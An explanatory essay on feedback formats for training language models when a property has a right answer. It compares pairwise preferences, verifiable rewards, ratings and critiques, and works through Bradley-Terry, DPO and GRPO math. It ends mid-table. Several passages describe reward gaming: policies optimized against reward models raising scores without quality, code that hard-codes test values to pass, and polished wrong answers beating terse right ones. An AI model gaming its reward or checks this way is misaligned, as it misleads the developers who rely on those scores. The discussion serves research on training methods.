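# When pairwise preference feedback is the wrong format for properties with ground truth

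## Properties with a right answer and four formats of feedback

Pairwise preference feedback is a common way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. The method developed around qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as warmth or clarity. Developers also use it for qualities that have a right answer, such as whether a sum is correct, a program is secure, or a claim about the world is true. These can be checked in a single answer, so other formats of feedback are possible. The evidence is mixed on how much a model loses by learning them from comparisons.

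Take "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. One response works out 17 × 20 = 340, slips and writes 17 × 4 = 58, and ends at 398. Another adds the two numbers and ends at 41. Both are wrong. Four formats of feedback would leave these records:

| Format | Response ending in 398 | Response ending in 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | better | worse |
| Verifiable reward | 0 | 0 |
| Scalar rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 1 |
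| Critique | "17 × 4 is 68, not 58. The method is sound." | "Adds where the question asks for a product." |

A pairwise preference (a pair, for short) is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A verifiable reward is a training score, often 1 or 0, that a checker gives to a single answer. Here the checker could be a few lines of code that compare the final number with 408. A scalar rating is a number on a fixed scale that a person or model gives to a single answer. The ratings in the table follow a sample scale from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), on which 2 means partially correct and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A stricter grader could reasonably give both responses a 1. A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong in an answer, and often where.

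If a correct 408 replaces the 41, the response ending in 398 becomes the worse of the pair instead of the better, although its text hasn't changed. Its reward is still 0 and its critique still holds. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formalises this difference by defining a rating as a function of one stretch of behaviour that returns a number from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a function of two that returns better, worse or equal.

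Ground truth is a fact about one answer, such as that 398 is wrong, and it doesn't depend on the other answers or on who is judging. Saying that 398 is better than 41 compares two answers, and the comparison depends on some view of what makes a mistake small. For a poem, there may be only comparisons of this kind. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed the results together and asked which was better, then compared this with asking who is president of the United States, a question with a right answer.

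### How much of the truth a checker can reach

Properties with ground truth differ considerably in how well they can be checked. A checker is anything used to determine whether an answer has the property, such as an answer key, a test suite, a code analyser or a model with reference documents.

Formal proofs are the most favourable case. The author, human or machine, writes every step in a language that a program can parse, and the proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The few remaining sources of error are a bug in the checker or a formal statement that differs from the theorem the author intended.

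Grading a numerical answer only requires comparing it with a reference answer. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final number in a box. A short program extracts the number and awards 1 if it equals 77. Because the program checks only the final number, bad reasoning that reaches 77 gets full marks. If the reference answer is wrong, the program marks correct answers wrong.

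The usual checker for a program is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Lambert illustrates this with a Fibonacci function and three tests, for inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that hard-coded those three values and returned zero for every other input would also pass. A failed test proves the program wrong if the test is correct, but the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how well the tested inputs represent the rest.

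Security is harder to verify. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that some precaution is necessary for security, because that would require observing that a system without it is secure. If a code analyser finds a real flaw, the code is insecure, but finding none is only weak evidence that the code is secure. A reward of 1 looks the same in a training log whether it was given for "no flaw found" or for a checked proof, even though the proof is much stronger evidence.

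A factual claim is true or false whatever the available evidence, but a checker can be no more reliable than the evidence it uses. One common measure, FActScore, splits a text into small factual statements and computes the share that retrieved passages support. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used it in *Varying Shades of Wrong* to grade biographies against Wikipedia. A true statement that Wikipedia omits lowers the score, and a false one that Wikipedia repeats raises it.

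Tone and taste have no right answer that a better measurement could get closer to, but a single prompt can involve both these properties and ones that do have a right answer. Lambert has another goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, which code can check, but only a reader can judge whether the poem is good.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 post on AI researcher Jason Wei's website, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists several criteria for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results track real quality with little noise. "Proportional" is a rule of thumb here, without a measured constant. The criteria are still useful because the examples above fail different ones. A security scan, for instance,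 can be fast and run at scale but still be a noisy guide to whether the code is secure.

### From feedback to a changed model

After a language model has learned to continue text from the web, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers. SFT makes each word of a good answer slightly more probable after its prompt, and it doesn't use bad answers.

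In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers sample several answers to each prompt from the model, with some randomness so that the answers differ. People compare the answers. Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer.

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

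$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The prompt is $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferable to", so the left side is the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ for that prompt. The hidden score $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ can be any real number, and $e$ is the constant 2.718… The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. With scores of 2 and 1, the judge picks the first answer about 73% of the time. Scores of −4 and −5 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The scale therefore has no zero point that could separate right from wrong.

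Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, which is about 0.31 for a difference of 1 and about 0.05 for a difference of 3.

Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from single answers labelled 1 or 0 instead of from pairs, and predict the probability that an answer is correct. On the two wrong products above, training an outcome reward model pushes both predictions towards zero, while training a Bradley-Terry model pushes the two scores apart.

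The next step updates the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the update shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy optimized hard enough against that approximation tends to end up reward hacking, which means the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't.

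Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Lambert credits it with making preference training much cheaper and simpler to run.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each and compares each score with the group's average. If a checker marks two of eight answers right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers first sample perhaps 16 answers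 per problem and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. GRPO therefore also relies on comparisons, but unlike with pairwise feedback, the checker has already scored each answer separately, so the developer can tell when a whole group has failed and respond.

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns from answers collected before training, often from other models. GRPO is online, meaning it learns from answers the current model has just produced. According to Lambert, several controlled studies found that DPO performs slightly worse than online reinforcement learning, and stale samples are one suspected reason. But the feedback format doesn't determine whether training is online or offline. An online version of DPO samples new answers and labels new pairs during training, and a developer can also run a checker over stored answers.

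The format also doesn't determine where the label comes from. A person can choose the better of two proofs, or a program can pair a solution that has the correct answer with one that doesn't. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, began as scalar ratings by a language model, and the top-rated answer was then paired with a lower-rated one. An experiment that compares DPO on human preferences with GRPO on answer checks changes the format, the source of the label and the freshness of the samples at once, so any of the three could explain a gap in the results.

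### Why pairs became standard, and what changed in 2024

In the history given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), direct scores came before pairwise comparisons. Early systems such as TAMER took scores from a human trainer. In 2011, two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of from numerical rewards.

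People usually justify pairwise feedback by saying that comparing is easier than scoring. Metz and colleagues say only that comparative feedback is widespread because researchers assume it is easier for people. People often add that judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one, a claim Lambert relies on. This is surely true of most tasks, but it is a reason to collect judgments instead of demonstrations, and it supports ratings or critiques just as well as pairwise comparisons.

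OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the template for RLHF, using comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In its early work, Anthropic had people mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to better or worse for training. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that most developers still train on such two-way choices and keep any ratings as side information. He regards the pairwise format as a convention and notes that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

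Training models on whether answers are right or wrong goes back at least to 2021, when one project taught models to label solutions to school arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. The approach spread after the autumn of 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a model with a fully public training recipe, and Lambert and the other developers coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They had first planned to say "ground truth rewards", but they used "ground truth" more narrowly, to mean a single reference answer, and a program can pass its tests in many different ways.

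Tülu 3 used verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts, after a stage with about a million preference pairs. OpenAI's o1 and R1, released in January 2025 by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, relied on verifiable rewards far more heavily, and the rest of the industry followed. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the time used for the underlying model's initial training. By 2026 a single research experiment on such training could take up to 100,000 hours. R1's last stage used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems but still used reward models trained on preference pairs for everything else, which is roughly the division one would expect from the grades of checkability.

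### The case against pairs, in four premises

The argument for using another format when a property has ground truth runs as follows:

1. The property belongs to one answer.
2. A pair does not record it.
3. The omission matters, because what never enters the training loss (the quantity that training drives down) cannot shape what the model learns.
4. Another format keeps the information at acceptable cost.

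It needs all four, and they are not equally secure.

Correctness is, almost by definition, a property of an individual answer, but a correct answer may not be a good one. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a study from Apple, points out that annotators who look only at factual or functional correctness may miss traits such as readability that separate a correct response from an excellent one. The premise therefore covers only the checkable part of an answer's quality, and the rest needs other methods.

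*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) illustrates what pairwise data can fail to record. It derives pairs from judgments of single answers on whether the model answered or declined as it should have, stayed faithful to the documents, was correct, and was complete. The first of these criteria on which two answers differ decides the preference, and ties are discarded. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 pairs remained. The discarded two-thirds included any two answers that were both faultless and any two that failed in the same way, and the finished dataset does not show which were which.

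There are two objections to this premise. First, when a checker builds every pair from one correct and one incorrect answer, the developer knows that "chosen" means "correct", even if a Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use that fact. Second, single-answer labels can carry less information than preferences. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which every such label is positive, so the labels add nothing to the samples, while preferences between the same samples let a learner quickly narrow down the unknown quantity. Similarly, if every program in a pool passes its tests, the test results can't distinguish between the programs, but a judge might still find differences worth learning.

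Whether the omission damages training is the least settled of the four. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme case by discarding every correct answer and having models judge which of two wrong ones was less wrong, for instance a path of length 8 against one of length 11 when the shortest path is 5. The judges agreed with a reference measure of wrongness at most 70.9% of the time. DPO on 4,000 such pairs nevertheless made the answers of a small model, Llama 3 8B, less wrong, and up to 7% of them became correct. The model would have learned nothing from the same material under GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward, because every answer in every group would have scored 0. The best pairs seemed to come from having a model score the wrong answers from 0 to 5 and keeping only pairs with a large gap, so the pairwise feedback depended heavily on single-answer scores.

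*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the question more generally, asking when a pairwise loss helps even though numerical scores for single answers are available. It models each score as the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt, as when a grader marks some questions harder than others. Fitting the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt part and so removes a source of bias, but it can increase random error. When the set of candidate scoring functions is finite, the paper's guarantee for fitting the scores directly includes a bias term that is absent from its guarantee for the pairwise loss. When the scores are linear in known features of the answers, neither loss is better in every case. The earlier experiments it reviews are also mixed, with pairs beating direct fitting in one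 study of mathematical reasoning and neither consistently ahead on Atari games.

These results deserve weight, but their measure somewhat favours comparisons. Lee and colleagues measure regret, the reward a system loses by not choosing the best answer available for a prompt. A scorer that ranks every set of answers perfectly has zero regret, even if it can't identify the prompts where the best available answer is false. Regret may be a suitable measure for picking the best of several candidate programs, but it is less clearly suitable for deciding whether a model should state something as fact.

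Whether the premise about cost holds depends on who or what does the checking. An answer key costs next to nothing per answer, while an expert who reads code for security flaws is expensive. A language model is a cheap judge, but it may be much less accurate when it judges answers singly than when it compares them. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a method that generates many solutions to a programming problem and selects among them by comparison. In a 500-pair test, its model judge was 86% accurate when it compared solutions and 59% accurate when it judged them singly, because it accepted most of the acceptable programs but also too many of the wrong ones. Even comparisons are hard to collect for long factual texts, advanced code and mathematics, according to the Apple study, since an annotator can easily miss one false statement among many.

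In the *OpenDeepThink* experiments, an online judge (a server that runs programs against tests) marked each program as accepted or wrong. A developer who has a checker like this doesn't need a model's opinion in either format. When no checker is available, a comparison may be the more accurate format, even for a property of a single answer.

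## What a comparison leaves out

Even if a judge never makes a mistake, comparisons can't settle how good any answer is in absolute terms. In the Bradley-Terry model this follows from one line of algebra. Take a reward model $r(x,y)$ and add some amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$. The amount can differ between prompts, but all answers to one prompt get the same. The difference between two scores becomes

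$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every preference probability stays as it was. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The training loss is the same too, which means that no amount of data can favour one version over the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function of the prompt.

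Suppose that both answers to one prompt are wrong, and 88% of judges prefer the one closer to correct. On another prompt, both answers are right, and 88% prefer the clearer explanation. A Bradley-Terry model fits both pairs with the same score gap of 2, and no score marks the point where answers become correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Developers sometimes set a zero by shifting the scores to average zero on each prompt. A score of zero then means that an answer is typical for that prompt, and the typical answer is wrong if the model always gets the prompt wrong.

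A reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the absolute level of its scores could carry some information about correctness. If it learns from many pairs that an arithmetic slip lowers a score by 2, it may also give low scores to every answer on a prompt where all the answers contain slips. But the training loss would not change if the model added 5 to the score of every answer about chemistry, so a developer who wants to rely on the level has to test it against labels on single answers.

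### Why training a policy doesn't need the level

There is a good reply to all this, which is that the missing amount also drops out of the next stage of training. In RLHF the policy $\pi$ maximises its expected score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the frozen starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

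The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best policy for one prompt, differentiate with respect to each answer's probability, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. This gives $r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\big)+\lambda=0$. Solving for $\pi$ yields

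$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Suppose the reference model answers 17 × 24 with 408 a fifth of the time and with 398 otherwise. If 408 scores 3, 398 scores 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy answers 408 about 65% of the time, and it does the same if the scores are 103 and 101.

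DPO depends on this cancellation. Solving the last formula for the score gives two terms added together. The first is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model. The second is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the formula's denominator. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and DPO can use the difference in the Bradley-Terry loss. GRPO also discards the overall level of the scores because it subtracts the group's average, so a checker that awarded 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0 would produce the same update.

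The reply also holds for a model too small to reach the best policy on every prompt at once, because $c(x)$ adds the same amount to every policy's expected score. If the aim is only to improve the model's answers to given prompts, the missing level doesn't matter. The answers compared can even include "I don't know", which the later section on factual claims discusses.

When every answer to a prompt is wrong, a 1-or-0 reward for correctness leaves the policy at the reference model, while preference feedback moves it towards answers that are less wrong but still false.

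### Decisions that need a level

The absolute level of a score matters when someone has to decide whether to use an answer at all. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a system generates $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which answer wins, but it can change whether the winner clears a fixed threshold. Pairwise comparisons don't determine that constant, so a system that relies only on them has no basis for rejecting all $N$ answers.

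In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-$N$ using a different measure, win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer beats one drawn from the reference model, with a tie counting half. They prove that if the reward model orders typical pairs correctly, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal by this measure. They also show that ordering pairs well doesn't guarantee a high expected true reward.

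For a property that is simply right or wrong, the two measures are closely related. If a system is right on a prompt with probability $p$ and the reference model with probability $q$, the win rate is

$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q).$$

A win rate of 60% therefore means a gain of 20 percentage points. It could be a rise from 80% correct to 100%, or from 0% to 20%, and in the second case four out of five answers are still wrong.

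Comparing answers across prompts raises the same difficulty. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer to one question at 3 and a wrong answer at 1, and scores two wrong answers to another question at 4 and 2. It has ordered each pair sensibly. But if a developer sends the lower-scoring of the two top answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer will get the correct one. If the developer instead filters training data by keeping everything above 2.5, one correct answer and one wrong answer will remain. Keeping the top answer for each prompt avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it also keeps a wrong answer for every prompt the model can't solve.

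One remedy is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no inherent advantage in the usual practice of restricting comparisons to a single prompt. A checker can easily pair a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another, though people may find it odd to judge whether a sum is better than a history answer. Such pairs put scores for different prompts on a common scale, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. A modest number of single-answer labels could then determine that constant.

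### Letting the judge reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero directly by offering annotators an outside option, "none of these is acceptable". They borrow the idea from economists' models of how people choose among products, in which buying nothing is also a choice. The outside option has its own value $C(x)$, the standard that an answer to this prompt must meet. Subtracting $C(x)$ from every score sets the outside option to 0. If $R(x,y_i)$ is the resulting score of answer $i$ out of $J$, the annotator picks that answer with probability

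$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the outside option's term, and because of it, adding the same constant to every score changes the probabilities. With scores of 3 and 1, annotators reject both answers about 4% of the time. With scores of −1 and −3, they reject both about 71% of the time. In both cases, those who choose an answer split 88 to 12. Rearranging the formula gives $R(x,y_i)=\log P(i)-\log P(\text{none})$, so a positive score means that annotators pick the answer more often than they reject the whole set.

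When there is only one answer, the formula reduces to $\sigma(R)$, which is how an outcome reward model turns a score into a probability of being correct. The repair therefore restores a judgment of single answers to the comparison. That judgment reflects what annotators find acceptable, so a false answer they find acceptable still scores above zero.

Rho and Lee tested the method in a simulation. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and generated two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from −1 to 1. These scores served as the ground truth, and any score above 0 counted as acceptable. To imitate an annotator, they added random noise to both scores and to the outside option's 0, then recorded whichever was highest. They trained the reward model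 on 10,000 of these choices.

On held-out prompts, false acceptances (unacceptable winners that the reward model scored above zero) rose from 104 with a single sample to 210 with best-of-32, while the average true quality of the winners improved. Both happened because a larger pool contains more good answers but also more bad ones whose scores are too high by chance, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours those with overestimated scores. A correct zero is therefore not enough when a system searches hard for a high score.

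They fixed this by raising the threshold as the number of answers grows. They collected scores on hard prompts, where they judged that fewer than 5% of answers were acceptable, and let $F(s)$ be the share of scores at or below $s$. They chose the threshold $\tau_N$ so that $F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$, which keeps the chance that the best of $N$ answers exceeds the threshold equal to the chance that a single answer exceeds zero. The threshold was 0.599 for 16 answers and 0.748 for 32. The system drew 16 answers, stopped if one exceeded the first threshold, and otherwise drew 16 more.

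False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, or from 54% of unacceptable winners to 16%. But the system also rejected 548 acceptable winners instead of 74, so its approval rate for acceptable winners fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Both arms used the reward model with the outside option, so the drop in false acceptances measures the effect of the higher threshold, not the advantage over a model trained on plain pairs. The simulated annotators also followed exactly the noise model that the method assumes.

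A developer who adopts the method has to keep the data's original proportions. If annotators reject most sets and the developer throws away half of those rejections to balance the dataset, every fitted score rises by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and some unacceptable answers end up with scores above zero. According to Rho and Lee, the developers of the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference discarded this signal entirely by removing the examples in which annotators had marked neither response as valid before training.

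### Gaps record agreement, not the cost of an error

Pairs do determine the gap between two scores, but the gap has a narrow meaning. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)},$$

so the gap measures how consistently judges choose one answer over the other. Imagine that 99% of judges prefer a correctly spelled answer to one with a typing error, which gives a gap of 4.6. Another pair differs only in a drug dose that is ten times too high in one answer, and just 60% of judges notice. That gap is 0.4, although the mistake could kill someone.

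A checker that never errs removes the inconsistency but creates another problem. The correct answer wins every time, so its win probability is 1 and its log-odds are infinite. The loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the two scores apart for as long as it runs. In practice the gap stops growing when training ends or something else limits it, and its final size depends partly on those choices. IPO, a variant of DPO, deliberately limits the gap by replacing the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target margin. In Zhao's simplified version, the loss is smallest when the policy has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed amount $m$, and it grows again if the increase exceeds $m$.

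An infinite score gap also undoes the penalty for drift, because the formula for the best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 has a gap of 1, so the odds of the right answer against the wrong one rise only by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$. Because this gap is finite, a mistaken label doesn't reduce the right answer's probability to zero. But the 1-or-0 reward doesn't record how serious an error is either, since a typing error that breaks a program and a flaw that deletes a database both score 0. Recording severity requires a graded reward or a separate judgment.

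The size of a gap is also hard to estimate when judges nearly always agree. The error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for a gap has $p(1-p)$ in its denominator, where $p$ is close to the preference probability. This product is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.88 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the same error in the probability produces a roughly tenfold larger error in the gap at 0.99. Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

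Gap sizes matter most when improving some answers makes others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, in this situation, no training method that uses only better-or-worse judgments can always select the best model available, because the judgments don't show how much a gain on one prompt is worth against a loss on another. In the paper's DPO run, the loss on some of the 100 validation examples it tracked grew steadily worse during training. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) similarly show that even unlimited, noise-free comparisons of fresh samples may not be enough to find an approximately optimal solution.

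Both results apply fully to tasks with many degrees of success, such as planning a trip. They matter less for a property that is only right or wrong. Every comparison that isn't a tie then pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the win rate minus the loss rate equals the difference in accuracy, as long as ties are included in the total number of comparisons.

### What happens to ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", so annotators have to express a strict preference even where there is none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this first among the model's limitations. Ties are common with checkable properties. If each answer to a prompt is right with probability $p$, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is at most half of all pairs, when $p$ is 0.5, and only 18% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1.

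The legal study mentioned earlier shows how much a pairwise dataset can lose in this way. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, four language models answered 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with six different sets of retrieved passages. Three sets contained the passage needed for the answer and three did not. Another language model labelled each of the 2,400 answers singly, using the passages and an expert's reference answer. Of the 3,600 comparisons, only the 1,220 without a tie became pairs:

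| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One answered and one declined, with the needed passage present | 610 |
| One answered and one declined, with the passage absent | 347 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

The labelling model marked 1,139 answers as correct or incorrect, but correctness decided only 56 pairs. This is partly because the researchers considered correctness only when the earlier criteria were tied. Ties on correctness itself explain much of the rest. The discarded labels were reasonably reliable, since four judge models agreed on correctness 94% of the time on average.

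Most of the surviving pairs compare an attempted answer with a refusal, and the two differ greatly in length. When the needed passage was present, the preferred answers averaged 94 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected refusals 11. A model trained on such pairs could learn to judge answers by their length instead of their legal content. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original pairs raised its accuracy at picking the better answer from 59.3% to 61.9%. When the researchers rewrote the answers to even out their lengths, the same procedure reached 81.8%. The test pairs also had balanced lengths, which favoured the second version, but the difference still suggests that the original pairs conveyed little about the intended criteria.

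The study also contains a result that favours pairs. On one test set, DPO improved accuracy by 35.3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers improved it by 1.9, so the rejected answers evidently helped. But DPO trains almost exactly what this test measures, and a fairer comparison would be with a model trained on all the single-answer labels, both good and bad.

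Developers can train on ties instead of discarding them. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) gives each tie a label of 0.5, halfway between a win and a defeat. The training loss for a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties brings scores closer together, while training on decided pairs separates them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modifies DPO for the same purpose.

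Keeping ties prevents a serious distortion, in which a small improvement looks as large as a big one. If a model improves from 98% correct to 99% on a prompt, its new answers beat its old ones in 67% of the comparisons that aren't ties. They would also win about 67% if the model had improved from 43% to 60%. With ties counted as half a win, the win rates are 50.5% and 58.5%. But a tie between two correct answers counts the same as a tie between two wrong ones, so recording ties still doesn't show how often the model is correct.

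### When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails

So far the argument has assumed that some set of hidden scores fits the judges' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Let $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the observed probability that $y$ wins when the data compare it with $y'$. They prove that, apart from constants, Bradley-Terry training minimises

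$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the observed and fitted chances of a win, and the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. If suitable scores exist, training recovers the observed probabilities. Otherwise it finds the closest set of probabilities that scores can produce.

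Even the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model can predict preferences poorly. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Such a cycle can arise when judges weigh correctness against clarity and length, but not from correctness alone, because a right answer beats a wrong one and any other pair ties.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the scores do exist if, for each prompt, the data-generating process draws the winning answer from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing answer independently from another, $p_-$. The fitted score is then $\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much more often an answer wins than loses in the dataset. It equals a degree of correctness only if the developer arranges the data that way. If a perfect checker supplies the pairs, correct answers never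 lose and incorrect ones never win, so the ratio is infinite or zero and the gaps between scores are again unlimited.

Developers often break the independence condition on purpose, such as when they edit a faulty answer into a good one and pair the two. Pukdee and colleagues give such pairs as an example of data that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. A program paired with its repaired version is one such pair.

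One test of the theory used artificial data with 16 items and known scores. With 131,072 comparisons that satisfied the assumption, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell to 0.028. With the same number that violated it, the error was 0.066, even though the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. More data can't eliminate the error in the second case, because no set of scores would reproduce those preferences.

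The choice of pairs also matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, while training on HH-RLHF, which has many safety comparisons, gave 74%. The HH-RLHF model separated its answers by nearly as wide a margin, but its training pairs covered fewer of the differences in the test. For factual or technical work, a large preference dataset may therefore contain few pairs whose answers differ in correctness.

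## How style and confidence enter judgments of truth

Even when a pair contains one right and one wrong answer, the right one doesn't always win. Judges usually give a single overall verdict, and that verdict also reflects how the answers read. Suppose that a judge's hidden score for an answer is

$$r = 2c + 0.5s,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ rates the presentation from 0 to 10. If two answers are equally well presented, the right one wins with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. But a terse right answer with $s=3$ scores 3.5, and a polished wrong one with $s=8$ scores 4, so the right answer wins only about 38% of the time. The two properties trade off at a fixed rate, with four points of presentation worth as much as being right. A reward model that fits these choices learns the sum, and a policy trained against it can gain as much reward by improving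 its presentation as by correcting its answer.

An overall rating from 1 to 10 would mix correctness and presentation in the same way. In a comparison, though, the term $2c$ cancels when both answers are right or both are wrong, so presentation alone decides. If a model is right 90% of the time on a prompt, presentation decides 82% of its pairs when the judge must always pick a winner.

Some developers' guidelines combine correctness and style in a single rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA collected, partly from annotators with relevant degrees or work experience. The guidelines tell annotators to mark an answer as "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. They prescribe the same mark for major differences in readability and formatting, so the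 mark alone doesn't show which reason applied.

The annotators also justified each choice in a sentence or two, and Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for words associated with different qualities:

| Subset | Correctness | Coherence | Length |
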